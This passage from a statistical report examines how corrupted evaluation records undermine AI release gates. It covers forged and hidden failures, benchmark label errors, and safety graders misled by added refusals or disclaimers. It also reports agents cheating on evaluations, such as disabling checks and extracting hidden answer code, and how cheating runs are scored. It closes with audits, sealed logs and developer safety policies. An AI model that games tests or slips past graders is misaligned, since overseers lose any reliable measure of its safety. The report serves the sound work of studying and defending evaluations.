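With the largest possible bet, just above 1.01, each safe record multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99, and the gate passes after 299 of them. This is equivalent to the fixed gate and has the same weakness, since one failure reduces the wealth to zero and flipping that record restores it. An evaluator who wants to allow for three hidden failures does best with a bet of about 0.7, which takes 941 records. A gate that is read only once needs 773, so being able to stop at any time requires about a fifth more data.

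A developer who collects 1,500 records with no recorded failure, at λ = 0.5, could publish a tolerance of either 899 forged passes or 6 hidden failures from the same test on the same file. The evaluator can quote 899 if only outsiders can add records and nobody can change the genuine ones. But if one annotator could have misgraded seven harmful answers, that exceeds the tolerance for hidden failures, and the test gives no guarantee for the release.

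The limit that holds for any method also applies here. If a system's true harm rate is 0.1%, its records look exactly like those of a system at the 1% limit where 90% of the records are forged passes, or where 0.9% of all records were flipped from harmful to safe. No test can be guaranteed to withstand more corruption than that, so 1,500 records from even an excellent system can't reliably demonstrate a tolerance of more than about 13 hidden failures.

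Khosravi and Huo list attacks that withhold genuine records as an open problem, along with offline attacks on tests that adjust their bets to the data. Withheld votes may be a minor worry for a ranking, but in a safety gate, deleting a failure helps an attacker almost as much as flipping it. At λ = 0.5, a deletion adds 0.683 to the log-wealth and a flip adds 0.688.

As in the fixed gate, forged records can block a safe system far more easily than they can release an unsafe one. With the same 1,500 clean records, seven forged failures bring the wealth back below 20 and cancel the certificate, while it would take 900 forged passes to cast doubt on it. The system can recover, but it needs about 137 more safe records to offset each forged failure.

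Tests that look for evidence of harm rather than safety can be even more sensitive to forged failures. Zhou and colleagues study auditors who choose each test case after seeing the earlier results and can sometimes finish after only 20 cases. After each result, their simplest test multiplies the wealth by the probability of that result at a lower success rate, divided by its probability at the required rate. If the required rate is 99% and the lower one is 90%, every failure multiplies the wealth by ten. Two forged failures at the start are then enough to push the wealth past the threshold of 20, and the test declares a sound system unsafe.

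## How many records are corrupted in practice

The calculations so far have assumed that the evaluator already knows the corruption budget k. Published audits of benchmarks, graders and test runs give some idea of what k should be. In the 300-record gate with a 1% threshold, one wrong grade can change the verdict, and most audits have found error rates well above one in 300. But most of these errors made good work look bad, so in a release gate they would cause false holds. Errors that hide harm, which can cause a false release, are harder to measure.

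### Benchmarks with wrong answers

The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem, and a second review of a random subsample found errors in about one in 20. Epoch AI compared this with the error rate of ImageNet, a long-established set of labelled photographs. In June 2026 a new audit found errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The gap between 5% and 42% is too large to be chance, so the second reviewers probably missed most of the errors. An evaluator who had set k from their findings would have set it too low by a factor of eight.

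Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the correction, but the rankings stayed similar. This is expected, because a model that solves a problem fails it if the answer key is wrong, and a model that makes a mistake will rarely give the same wrong answer as the key. Such errors barely affect a ranking, since every model loses points on the same problems, but they don't cancel out when a release gate compares one system with a fixed threshold.

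OpenAI found errors in the same direction in programming benchmarks. Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes with hidden tests, and a system succeeds only if its code passes all of them. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

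That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the true number may be higher because the audit left out 362 tasks. By comparison, only 20 tasks separated the best model from the sixth-best in Khosravi and Huo's data. Three experts had reviewed every task to remove this kind of flaw before the benchmark's release in 2024.

OpenAI audited tasks that its model tended to fail, so it was likely to find good work marked as failed but not bad work marked as passed. OpenAI had other evidence of undeserved passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and every model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions from its training data.

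OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

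Some of these tasks had tests too weak to catch incomplete work, the flaw that produces false passes. This was the label the engineers chose most often on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Two careful reviews of the same tasks therefore differed more than twofold in how often they found the error that matters most for a false release.

A broken task doesn't always produce a wrong record. The best model on SWE-Bench Pro had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so the broken tasks it passed must have made up at least 7.7% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 14.4% by the engineers'. Some of those passes may be deserved, since a capable system can sometimes guess what an unclear task requires. OpenAI also builds models that are scored on these benchmarks, and broken tasks excuse some of those models' failures.

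### Labels in safety benchmarks

Audits of safety benchmarks tend to be smaller. They are also difficult because people disagree about what is harmful, a problem that mostly doesn't arise in mathematics.

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled "safe" or "harmful". The new labels matched the old ones for 72% of prompts. Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose prompts on which their classifiers were unsure, so the 28% mismatch rate can't be applied to the whole collection. Some mismatches also may not be errors in the old labels, since people who labelled the same prompt agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance).

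*Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests an automated detector of AI misbehaviour on 24 alignment benchmarks and includes a manual review of 311 disputed items. The detector was wrong on 79 of them, while the benchmark's label was clearly defective on 89 and questionable on 46. Another 75 were borderline cases of the behaviour in question, and 22 remained unclassified. Among nine items from StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, the review found no detector errors but three evasive answers that the benchmark had scored as harmful. An evaluator who counts every disagreement with a label as a detector error will therefore sometimes be counting errors in the labels.

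In some datasets, reviewers change few of the safety labels. For *ATBench* (2026), a collection of AI agents' runs with safety labels, graduate students checked every run after automated filtering. They changed five verdicts, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. They also made 165 corrections to more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk, so they evidently read the runs closely.

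Searches for bad labels usually miss some. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) checked preference and multiple-choice benchmarks using a method from educational testing that relates the chance of a correct answer to the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, but so were 3% of the items it did not flag. At that rate, 300 records that passed the check would still include about nine doubtful ones. Land and Bikel add that new benchmarks often copy labels from older ones, including the errors.

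### Automated graders

The labels that matter in a release gate are the grades on the system's answers, which usually come from another language model. A grader can miss harmful answers or flag safe ones as harmful, and the two error rates have very different effects.

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) includes a check of its automated grader. One person graded 100 randomly chosen answers without seeing the automated labels and found 15 harmful ones. The grader had caught 14 of these and had flagged none of the other 85 as harmful. The person also graded 50 answers chosen from particular categories. Across the whole check, the grader had labelled 29 answers to certain kinds of input as misunderstandings of the question. Two of these were harmful, and a gate that treated misunderstandings as safe would have missed them.

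These are good results, but the sample is too small to support a strict gate. By the exact binomial bound, the miss rate could be as high as 28% and the false-alarm rate as high as 3.5%. A 3.5% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false failures in 300 safe records, and the gate permits none. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator would have to check 2,995 safe answers without finding a false alarm.

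A grader's miss rate can also change with the style of the answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 600 replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. Of these, 300 were labelled "harmful" and 300 were refusals. They added a fixed piece of text before or after each reply and compared the verdicts of eight graders with and without the addition. The table shows some of the results for the harmful replies.

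| Grader | Added text | Verdicts changed to "safe" | Verdicts changed to "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Token refusal | 58 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Claim of educational use | 34 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Token refusal | 23 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Moralising ending | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Disclaimer | 0 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini missed nine of the 300 harmful replies (3%) when they were unaltered and 65 (22%) when they began with a token refusal. Llama Guard 4, a model built to filter unsafe content, missed 23 (8%) of the unaltered replies and 56 (19%) when they included an added claim of educational purpose. Some other additions made a grader stricter.

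Llama Guard 4's errors are systematic, so a majority vote over repeated grades would not remove them. When it graded the replies with the educational claim three times, 11.9% changed to "safe" every time. DeepSeek's model, by contrast, gave inconsistent verdicts on 4.8% of replies when it graded identical text three times, and none of the additions had a larger effect than that.

The weakness depends on the grader and its instructions. GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct verdicts under the token refusal, but only 1.7% when instructed to ignore tone and judge only the content. Another filter model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never changed more than 1.2%. The graders were mostly small models and the replies came from old ones, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

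Zhou, Ye and colleagues also had people check 145 items. Among 56 supposed refusals whose verdicts had changed, ten contained harmful content that a reader could act on. These ten were role-played answers that resembled refusals, and the classifier that produced the benchmark's labels had missed the harm. For a release gate, this incidental finding is more worrying than the effect of the added text. The sample wasn't random, so ten in 56 is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. They put the overall label noise at about 8%.

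### When grading errors cause a false release

Let h be the true harm rate, s the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. The recorded harm rate is then, on average,

$$h\,s+(1-h)\,f$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives this formula for a grader that marks answers as correct or incorrect, and it also applies to grading harm. When harm is rare, the second term easily dominates. At a harm rate of 1%, there are 99 safe answers for each harmful one, so the recorded rate falls below the true rate only if the miss rate is more than 99 times the false-alarm rate.

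The table shows how often a system passes the 300-record gate with different graders, assuming that each answer is graded independently.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | System with 1% harm passes | System with 0.1% harm passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.9% | 74.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 56.5% |
| 20% | 0% | 9.0% | 78.7% |
| 50% | 0% | 22.2% | 86.1% |
| 90% | 0% | 74.1% | 97.0% |

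A grader that errs at random on 1% of answers causes fewer false releases than a perfect grader, but it blocks a good system 96% of the time. False releases increase greatly only when the grader misses much of the harm and rarely raises a false alarm. This can happen when the grader doesn't recognise one kind of harm. Under the token refusal, GPT-4o-mini changed 46% of its correct verdicts on disinformation and 44% on sexual content, but none of 17 on hacking. An average miss rate over all categories is therefore a poor estimate of how much harm the grader will miss in a system whose harmful answers fall mostly into one category.

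Training can push a system towards harmful answers that the grader can't recognise. Suppose 2% of a system's answers are harmful and the grader recognises half of them. The recorded rate is 1%, so the system passes 4.9% of the time. The developer then trains the system with the same grader, which reduces the harmful answers the grader can recognise to 0.1% of all answers. The true harm rate is now 1.1%, still above the threshold, but the system passes 74% of the time. The grader misses 91% of the harmful answers after training, up from 50%. Fresh test prompts don't help, because the grader misses the same kinds of harm on them.

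#### Correcting the estimate

If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true harm rate:

$$\hat h=\frac{\text{recorded rate}-f}{s-f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this correction, which dates to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. The paper estimates s and f from a calibration set of answers with known labels and gives a confidence interval for the result.

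The correction works much better for common outcomes than for rare harms. Suppose the grader records five failures in 300 answers and catches 93% of harmful answers. The corrected harm rate is 0.72%, below the threshold, if the grader's false-alarm rate is 1%, but rises to 1.26%, above the threshold, if the false-alarm rate is 0.5%. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the estimate is negative. To measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within a quarter of a percentage point, the evaluator needs about 6,100 safe answers with reliable human grades, twenty times the size of the test.

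The miss rate is also hard to measure. A random sample of 300 answers from a system at the limit contains only about three harmful ones, so the evaluator has to find harmful answers elsewhere, often from other models. The correction then assumes that the grader catches the same share of harmful answers from the system under test. If GPT-4o-mini catches 97% of harmful answers in calibration but 78% in the test because the style is different, the corrected estimate is 0.81% when the true harm rate is 1%.

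### Agents that cheat

The system under test can create bad records even when the grader follows its rules correctly. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They searched CAISI's past evaluations for successes that depended on cheating:

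| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Finding answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (software vulnerabilities) | Crashing the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

These are minimum figures. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that reading every transcript by hand was infeasible, so three AI models reviewed each one. A case counted if their average confidence was at least five out of ten. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* points out that manual spot checks can easily miss behaviour this rare. For example, if one of 300 runs involves cheating, someone who reads 30 transcripts at random has a 10% chance of finding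 it.

Averages over many models can also mislead. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other nine models. An evaluator deciding whether to release GPT-5 needs that model's rate rather than the average.

Cheating attempts are much more common than cheating runs that get counted as successes. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it at least sometimes. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, in The Next Web, gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, those results count no cheating run as a success. Asking the models would not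 have been enough to identify the cheating, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

#### One model, three results

Evaluators who find cheating runs must then decide how to score them. CAISI suggests discarding them if they are rare and automatically marking them as failures if they are common. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, showed how much this choice can matter when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

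| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The three estimates use the same runs but differ by a factor of at least 24. Discarding the cheating runs produced such a wide interval because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that provide the most information. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

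Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. If cheating runs count as failures, the whole interval lies below the limit. If they count as successes, the estimate is far above it, and if they are discarded, the result is inconclusive. METR counts them as failures by default, which is sensible for measuring what a model can do within the rules. For a test meant to detect dangerous capabilities, this is the less cautious choice, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

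METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. When corrupted records make an independent measurement unusable, the decision may depend on the developer's own data.

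### Does the worst case exaggerate?

Applied to 300 records, the measured rates give very different counts depending on the type of error.

| Source of error | Affected records in 300 | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the original FrontierMath | 126 | Good work fails |
| Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified | at least 49 | Good work fails |
| Weak tests in SWE-Bench Pro | 12 to 28 | Bad work passes |
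| Cheating on CVE-Bench | at least 14 | System looks more capable |
| Cheating on Cybench | at least 1 | System looks more capable |
| Harm that Llama Guard 4 misses, normal style | 0.2 | System looks safer |
| Harm that GPT-4o-mini misses after a token refusal | 0.7 | System looks safer |

The benchmark figures count flawed items, not all of which lead to a wrong record. The last two rows assume a harm rate of 1%, or about three harmful answers in 300. Their values are low because a grader has few harmful answers to miss.

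An attacker who can hide one failure raises the chance of a false release from 4.9% to 19.8%. A grader that misses harmful answers at random would have to miss 46% of them to raise the chance as much, and 86% to match an attacker who hides three failures. Measured miss rates were mostly between 3% and 8%, and around 20% for the most misleading styles. Worst-case analysis therefore exaggerates the risk of a false release from ordinary grading errors.

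It exaggerates much less if the system's harmful answers are the kind the grader handles worst. GPT-4o-mini's 46% for disinformation after a token refusal harms the gate about as much as an attacker who hides one failure. A small allowance would still cover it. The gate that allows for three hidden failures needs 773 clean records and keeps false releases below 5% as long as the grader catches at least 39% of harmful answers.

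But a budget of three corrupted records is too small if the grader never recognises the system's main type of harm. A system with a 5% harm rate, all from that type of harm, would have about 15 hidden failures in 300 records and would pass every time if the grader raised no false alarms. Collecting more records would not help, because the number of hidden failures would grow in proportion.

False holds are the more common problem, and a larger k makes them worse. If a grader errs at random on 1% of answers, a system with a 0.1% harm rate has a 3.6% chance of producing 300 clean records and a 0.02% chance of producing 773. A developer whose system is held has good reason to recheck the recorded failures, but rechecking only those won't find any harms the grader missed.

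## When a release decision is robust

Corrupted records are common enough that an evaluator can't simply assume there are none. A decision to release can still be sound if the evaluator can defend five premises:

1. No single record can move the result by more than a known amount.
2. Evidence sets an upper limit on the number of corrupted records.
3. The test tolerates at least that many.
4. No shared grader, script or setting can corrupt more records than the limit allows.
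5. The error level covers every candidate the developer tried, including those it never submitted.

Together, these five assumptions imply that an unsafe system passes with probability at most δ, as long as the test prompts resemble real use. If any of the five is false, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Pass/fail grading automatically limits each record's influence, but normalised importance weights don't. In Ozisik and Thomas's experiments, one forged trajectory got a worse policy released. An evaluator can't rule this out by checking the weights already in the file, because a forged record can weigh far more than any genuine one. The evaluator has to calculate the largest weight a record could have.

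An evidence-based limit on the number of corrupted records can still be wrong. Second reviewers of FrontierMath found errors in about 5% of problems, but a later audit found errors in 42%.

A decision may also be fragile because the test tolerates too few hidden failures. Suppose an evaluator knows from years of checks that its graders never hide more than one failure in a test. Even with this evidence, a decision based on the 300-record gate with a 1% threshold is fragile, because that gate tolerates no hidden failures. With 473 clean records, the test would tolerate one, so the same evidence would be enough to make the decision robust.

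Past error counts usually come from separate mistakes, so they are a poor guide to mistakes that affect every record at once. When CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access, that setting applied to all 500 tasks, so an allowance of ten or even 100 corrupted records would not have covered it.

Choosing among many candidates can make a release decision unreliable even if nobody alters a record. A developer with 27 candidates, all exactly at the limit, has a 74% chance that at least one passes the 300-record gate.

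An evaluator can ensure in advance that most of these premises hold by grading pass/fail, collecting more records, using several graders and agreeing on the number of candidates. The number of corrupted records is harder to establish because someone has to inspect the records.

### How many records to recheck

In an audit, someone draws records at random and compares each one with the original transcript. If D of N records are corrupted and the auditor checks m, the chance of finding none of them is

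$$\frac{\binom{N-D}{m}}{\binom{N}{m}}\approx\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)^{D}$$

The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one corrupted record among 1,000.

| Corrupted records in 1,000 | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 100 | 29 |

When only a few records may be corrupted, enlarging the test is often less work than auditing the file. Finding even one of five corrupted records means checking nearly half the file. To allow for five hidden failures, the 1% gate needs 1,049 clean records instead of 299, and an automated grader can process the extra 750 quickly. An audit is more practical when many records may be corrupted. Allowing for 50 hidden failures would take about 6,300 clean records, but an auditor who makes 57 checks will very probably find at least one of them.

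How the auditor responds to a bad record matters as much as the sample size. Finding one in 57 random checks suggests that the whole file contains about 17. Correcting that one and approving the rest would achieve almost nothing, so the sensible response is to regrade every record.

These numbers also depend on the auditor recognising every corrupted record on sight. An auditor who recognises only half of them needs about 900 checks instead of 450 to find one of five corrupted records.

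An evaluator could use an audit to show that there are very few hidden failures. A system at the 1% limit produces four or fewer failures in 1,000 records with probability 2.87%. To keep the total error probability within 5%, the evaluator could accept 1,000 recorded passes only if an audit rules out five or more hidden failures with an error probability of at most 2.13%. That audit takes 536 checks.

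But if those 536 checks are reliable and find no failures, the checked answers pass the 1% gate by themselves, and 299 would have been enough. Similarly, at a stricter threshold, it takes roughly 3,000 careful checks to show that fewer than one record in 1,000 hides a failure, and 3,000 answers with no failures pass a 0.1% gate directly. For rare harms, random rechecking is a quick way to discover that many failures are hidden but an inefficient way to show that few are. An evaluator who can get several hundred careful grades should use them as the test.

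A cheap, less accurate reviewer that reads every transcript can outperform a careful one that reads only half. Suppose five of 1,000 transcripts are corrupted, and an automated reviewer that examines them all has a 50% chance of recognising each corrupted one independently. It has a 96.9% chance of flagging at least one. CAISI searched for cheating in a similar way. It started with deliberately "overzealous" reviewer models, which raised too many alarms, and had people check what they flagged. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them each task's intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating.

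The 96.9% figure holds only if the reviewer's misses are independent. A reviewer that shares the original grader's blind spot could miss all five records, and reading more transcripts wouldn't help.

### Risk-limiting audits of elections

Election officials face the same problem with millions of records, and statisticians developed risk-limiting audits to address it. In these audits, officials examine paper ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops before a full count when the reported outcome is wrong, whether because of a software bug, a broken machine or fraud. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes two versions with a risk limit of 10%.

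The simpler version, ballot polling, needs only the reported result and the ballots. It is a betting test like those for leaderboards. Suppose the winner reportedly received 60% of the vote. The auditors start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.18 for every sampled ballot for the winner and by 0.82 for every sampled ballot for someone else, and stop when the score passes 9.9. Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner would be enough, because 1.18¹⁴ is 10.15. If the score falls below 0.011, they move to a full count.

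On average this takes 120 ballots if the winner's true share is 60%, and 3,860 if it is 52%. The size of the electorate hardly matters. Lindeman and Stark calculate that checking about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California.

A comparison audit also uses the machine's reading of each ballot. The auditors check whether the machine read the sampled ballots correctly. The number they need depends on the diluted margin m, which is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots cast. Suppose that 10,000 people voted, and that the machines counted 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. The diluted margin is 5%, and if every sampled ballot matches, the auditors can stop after

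$$n\ge\frac{4.8}{m}=\frac{4.8}{0.05}=96$$

ballots. If one of the sampled ballots shows that the machine overstated the lead by one vote, they need 124. If the machine gave the winner a vote that belonged to the runner-up, they need 236. Such an error weighs more heavily because a working machine should almost never make it.

The comparison audit needs far fewer ballots when the result is narrow, because its sample grows with 1/m while the polling audit's grows roughly with 1/m². In a two-way race that ends 52% to 48%, the comparison audit needs 120 matching ballots, while the polling audit needs an average of 3,860 ballots.

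In 2011, auditors in Merced County, California, confirmed the results of two city contests by checking 198 of 7,120 ballots, all of which matched. They took two precautions that evaluators of AI systems could copy. Each of the four people present contributed two digits to the number that determined the random sample, so no one person could choose which ballots to check. The organisers had published the software's reading of every ballot beforehand, so nobody could alter a reading after learning which ballots were in the sample.

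An evaluator could use a comparison audit for tests that compare two models. If a new model wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons and loses the other 450, the diluted margin is 10%, and 48 matching checks confirm the lead at the 10% risk limit. These checks confirm only that the new model won more of these 1,000 comparisons. An election counts every vote, but these comparisons are a sample of those the evaluator could have run, so the evaluator must still allow for chance.

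The method is much less useful for a gate that tests for rare harms. One hidden failure reverses a release in the 300-record gate, and an auditor has to check 270 of the 300 records for a 90% chance of finding it, which is almost a full recount. Lindeman and Stark also assume that each ballot has one correct interpretation under rules that officials set beforehand. Many harmful answers have no such interpretation, because careful annotators disagree about them.

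Later election audits use some of the same mathematics as the sequential tests for AI models. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) cites RiLACS, a method that relies on confidence sequences.

### Logs, second graders and duplicate runs

Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without separate evidence that no one has altered, added or lost ballots. Officials also need a manifest, a list of how many ballots each box contains, because an auditor can't draw a ballot at random from a box that isn't on the list.

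In an AI evaluation, the transcripts take the place of the ballots, and a list of all planned runs can serve as the manifest. Different measures protect against different threats:

| Measure | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed log | Editing or deleting records later | Mistakes and forgeries present when the record enters the log |
| Independent regrading | Wrong grades on genuine transcripts | Missing or invented transcripts, and errors both graders make |
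| Independent duplicate run | Invented transcripts and faulty settings at one site | Flawed tasks that both sites use |
| List of runs registered in advance | Withholding whole runs | Errors within a run |

A sealed log chains records together. For each record, the software calculates a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the record and the previous fingerprint. Changing or removing one record therefore changes every later fingerprint. If the evaluator publishes the last fingerprint before analysis begins, anyone who later receives the log can detect an edit.

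O'Hare (2026) does something like this for a research paper, *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*. The first page states that all results come from a ledger of 10,800 entries and prints a 12-character hash. A hash that short is enough to catch an accidental change, but someone with a lot of computing power could find a different entry that matches all 12 characters, so a seal against fraud needs the full hash.

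OpenAI has proposed a related protection for its training runs, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company recommends storing agents' transcripts in accounts that allow each file to be written only once, partly to make it harder for agents to cover their tracks.

Sealing the log also reduces the number of records a test needs, because the evaluator then has to allow only for forged additions. This works only if the grades are right, since sealing the log preserves wrong grades too.

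Regrading covers that gap if the second grader doesn't see the first grade and checks the records marked "safe" as well. Using several graders also helps improve the grading criteria. CAISI looked for transcripts on which its reviewer models disagreed and used them to find and rewrite unclear criteria.

Duplicate runs have limited power to expose tampering. Suppose a developer reports no failures in 300 answers, and an independent laboratory finds five in another 300. If both runs were honest and the system was the same, all five failures would fall in the laboratory's run 3.1% of the time, so the result is suspicious but far from proof. The laboratory's run is more useful as a replacement for the developer's, because the gate then uses records the developer never controlled.

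Publishing transcripts lets people find problems that the evaluator didn't think to look for. CAISI cites SWE-bench, whose maintainers host logs of the runs on its leaderboard. When people discovered that agents could find solutions in the code's history, outsiders used those logs to check how much this had affected the results. Evaluators who need to keep their tasks secret could publish a representative subset.

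Whoever approves a release should also recompute the verdict from the protected records. O'Hare's system applies this idea to changes in a shared decision rule. A neutral body receives a short description of each proposed change and works out the resulting edit itself, so a submitter can't describe one change and supply another.

### Combining several gates

A developer often has more than one test, and the rule for combining them determines which verdict is easier to fake. If every gate must pass, an attacker who wants a release has to reverse every gate that fails, but can block a release by reversing only one. Let rⱼ be the reversal count of gate j. If the gates use separate records, the numbers of changes needed are

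$$k_{\text{release}}=\sum_{j\ \text{failing}} r_j\qquad\qquad k_{\text{hold}}=\min_j r_j$$

where the first applies to a system that is being held and the second to one that has passed every gate. If a single pass is enough, the formulas swap. Reversing the easiest gate then produces a release, and blocking one means reversing every gate that passed.

The table compares three ways of combining three independent 300-record gates.

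| Rule for release | System at 1% harm in every gate is released | System at 0.1% harm in every gate is released | Flips to release after one failure in each gate | Flips to block after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must pass | 0.01% | 41% | 3 | 1 |
| Two of three must pass | 0.7% | 83% | 2 | 2 |
| Any one may pass | 14% | 98% | 1 | 3 |

The two-out-of-three rule is an attractive compromise if the gates repeat the same test, but a bad rule if they cover different harms. A system with a harm rate of 0.1% for privacy and self-harm but 1% for weapons would be released 57% of the time, because passing the privacy and self-harm gates is enough. If it had to pass all three, it would be released 2.7% of the time.

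Requiring every gate to pass is therefore the right choice for separate harms, but it makes sabotage and accidental false holds more likely. With ten gates, the 0.1% system would pass them all only 5% of the time. A developer can reduce this problem by collecting enough records for each gate that one or two bad grades no longer decide the result.

The extra protection against false release also disappears if the gates share a weakness. If one automated grader scores all three gates and doesn't recognise harmful answers written in an evasive style, the same mistake can turn three failures into three passes. The evaluator should count how many separate people, models and scripts would have to go wrong for an unsafe model to be released, since that number can be much smaller than the number of gates.

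### Release rules at AI developers

Companies that build the most capable models have rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September.

METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template that developers can adapt, ties decisions most directly to test scores. The developer sets thresholds for certain benchmarks and applies stronger measures if a model's scores exceed them. The template calls benchmarks only an approximate proxy for dangerous capabilities, so its thresholds are conservative.

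Broken tasks mostly make correct solutions fail. If a system has to prove it is safe, this error only delays it. For a capability threshold like this, the error is dangerous because it makes a capable model look less dangerous than it is. If 16% of tasks are broken and always count as failures, a model that solves 90% of the sound ones scores 75.6%, so a threshold of 80% would miss it. To act at the intended level of ability, the developer would have to lower the threshold to about 67%, which requires knowing how many tasks are broken.

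#### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company classifies risky capabilities, relies more on judgement. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had not reached a final decision but paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that, after more evaluations, it believed Astra met the threshold.

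OpenAI says that a model at the Critical level, given suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. This description includes no success rate or number of trials, so nobody can calculate a reversal count for it.

That isn't necessarily a flaw. Estimating a harm rate takes many records because it measures how often something happens. The Critical level depends on what a model can do, which a few convincing demonstrations can establish. The evaluator can examine those few transcripts closely to confirm that the model really did what they show. Statistics matter more for showing that a model lacks the ability, because failed attempts may only mean that the evaluators gave it poor tools or broken tasks.

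OpenAI handled this difficulty well by pausing early, when it couldn't rule out the danger. Like a release gate, this approach required evidence that the risk had been ruled out before work could proceed. Corrupted records could then cause a dangerous mistake only by falsely providing that evidence.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties for models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, for internal use where a model might get around human oversight.

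#### Safety cases and vetoes

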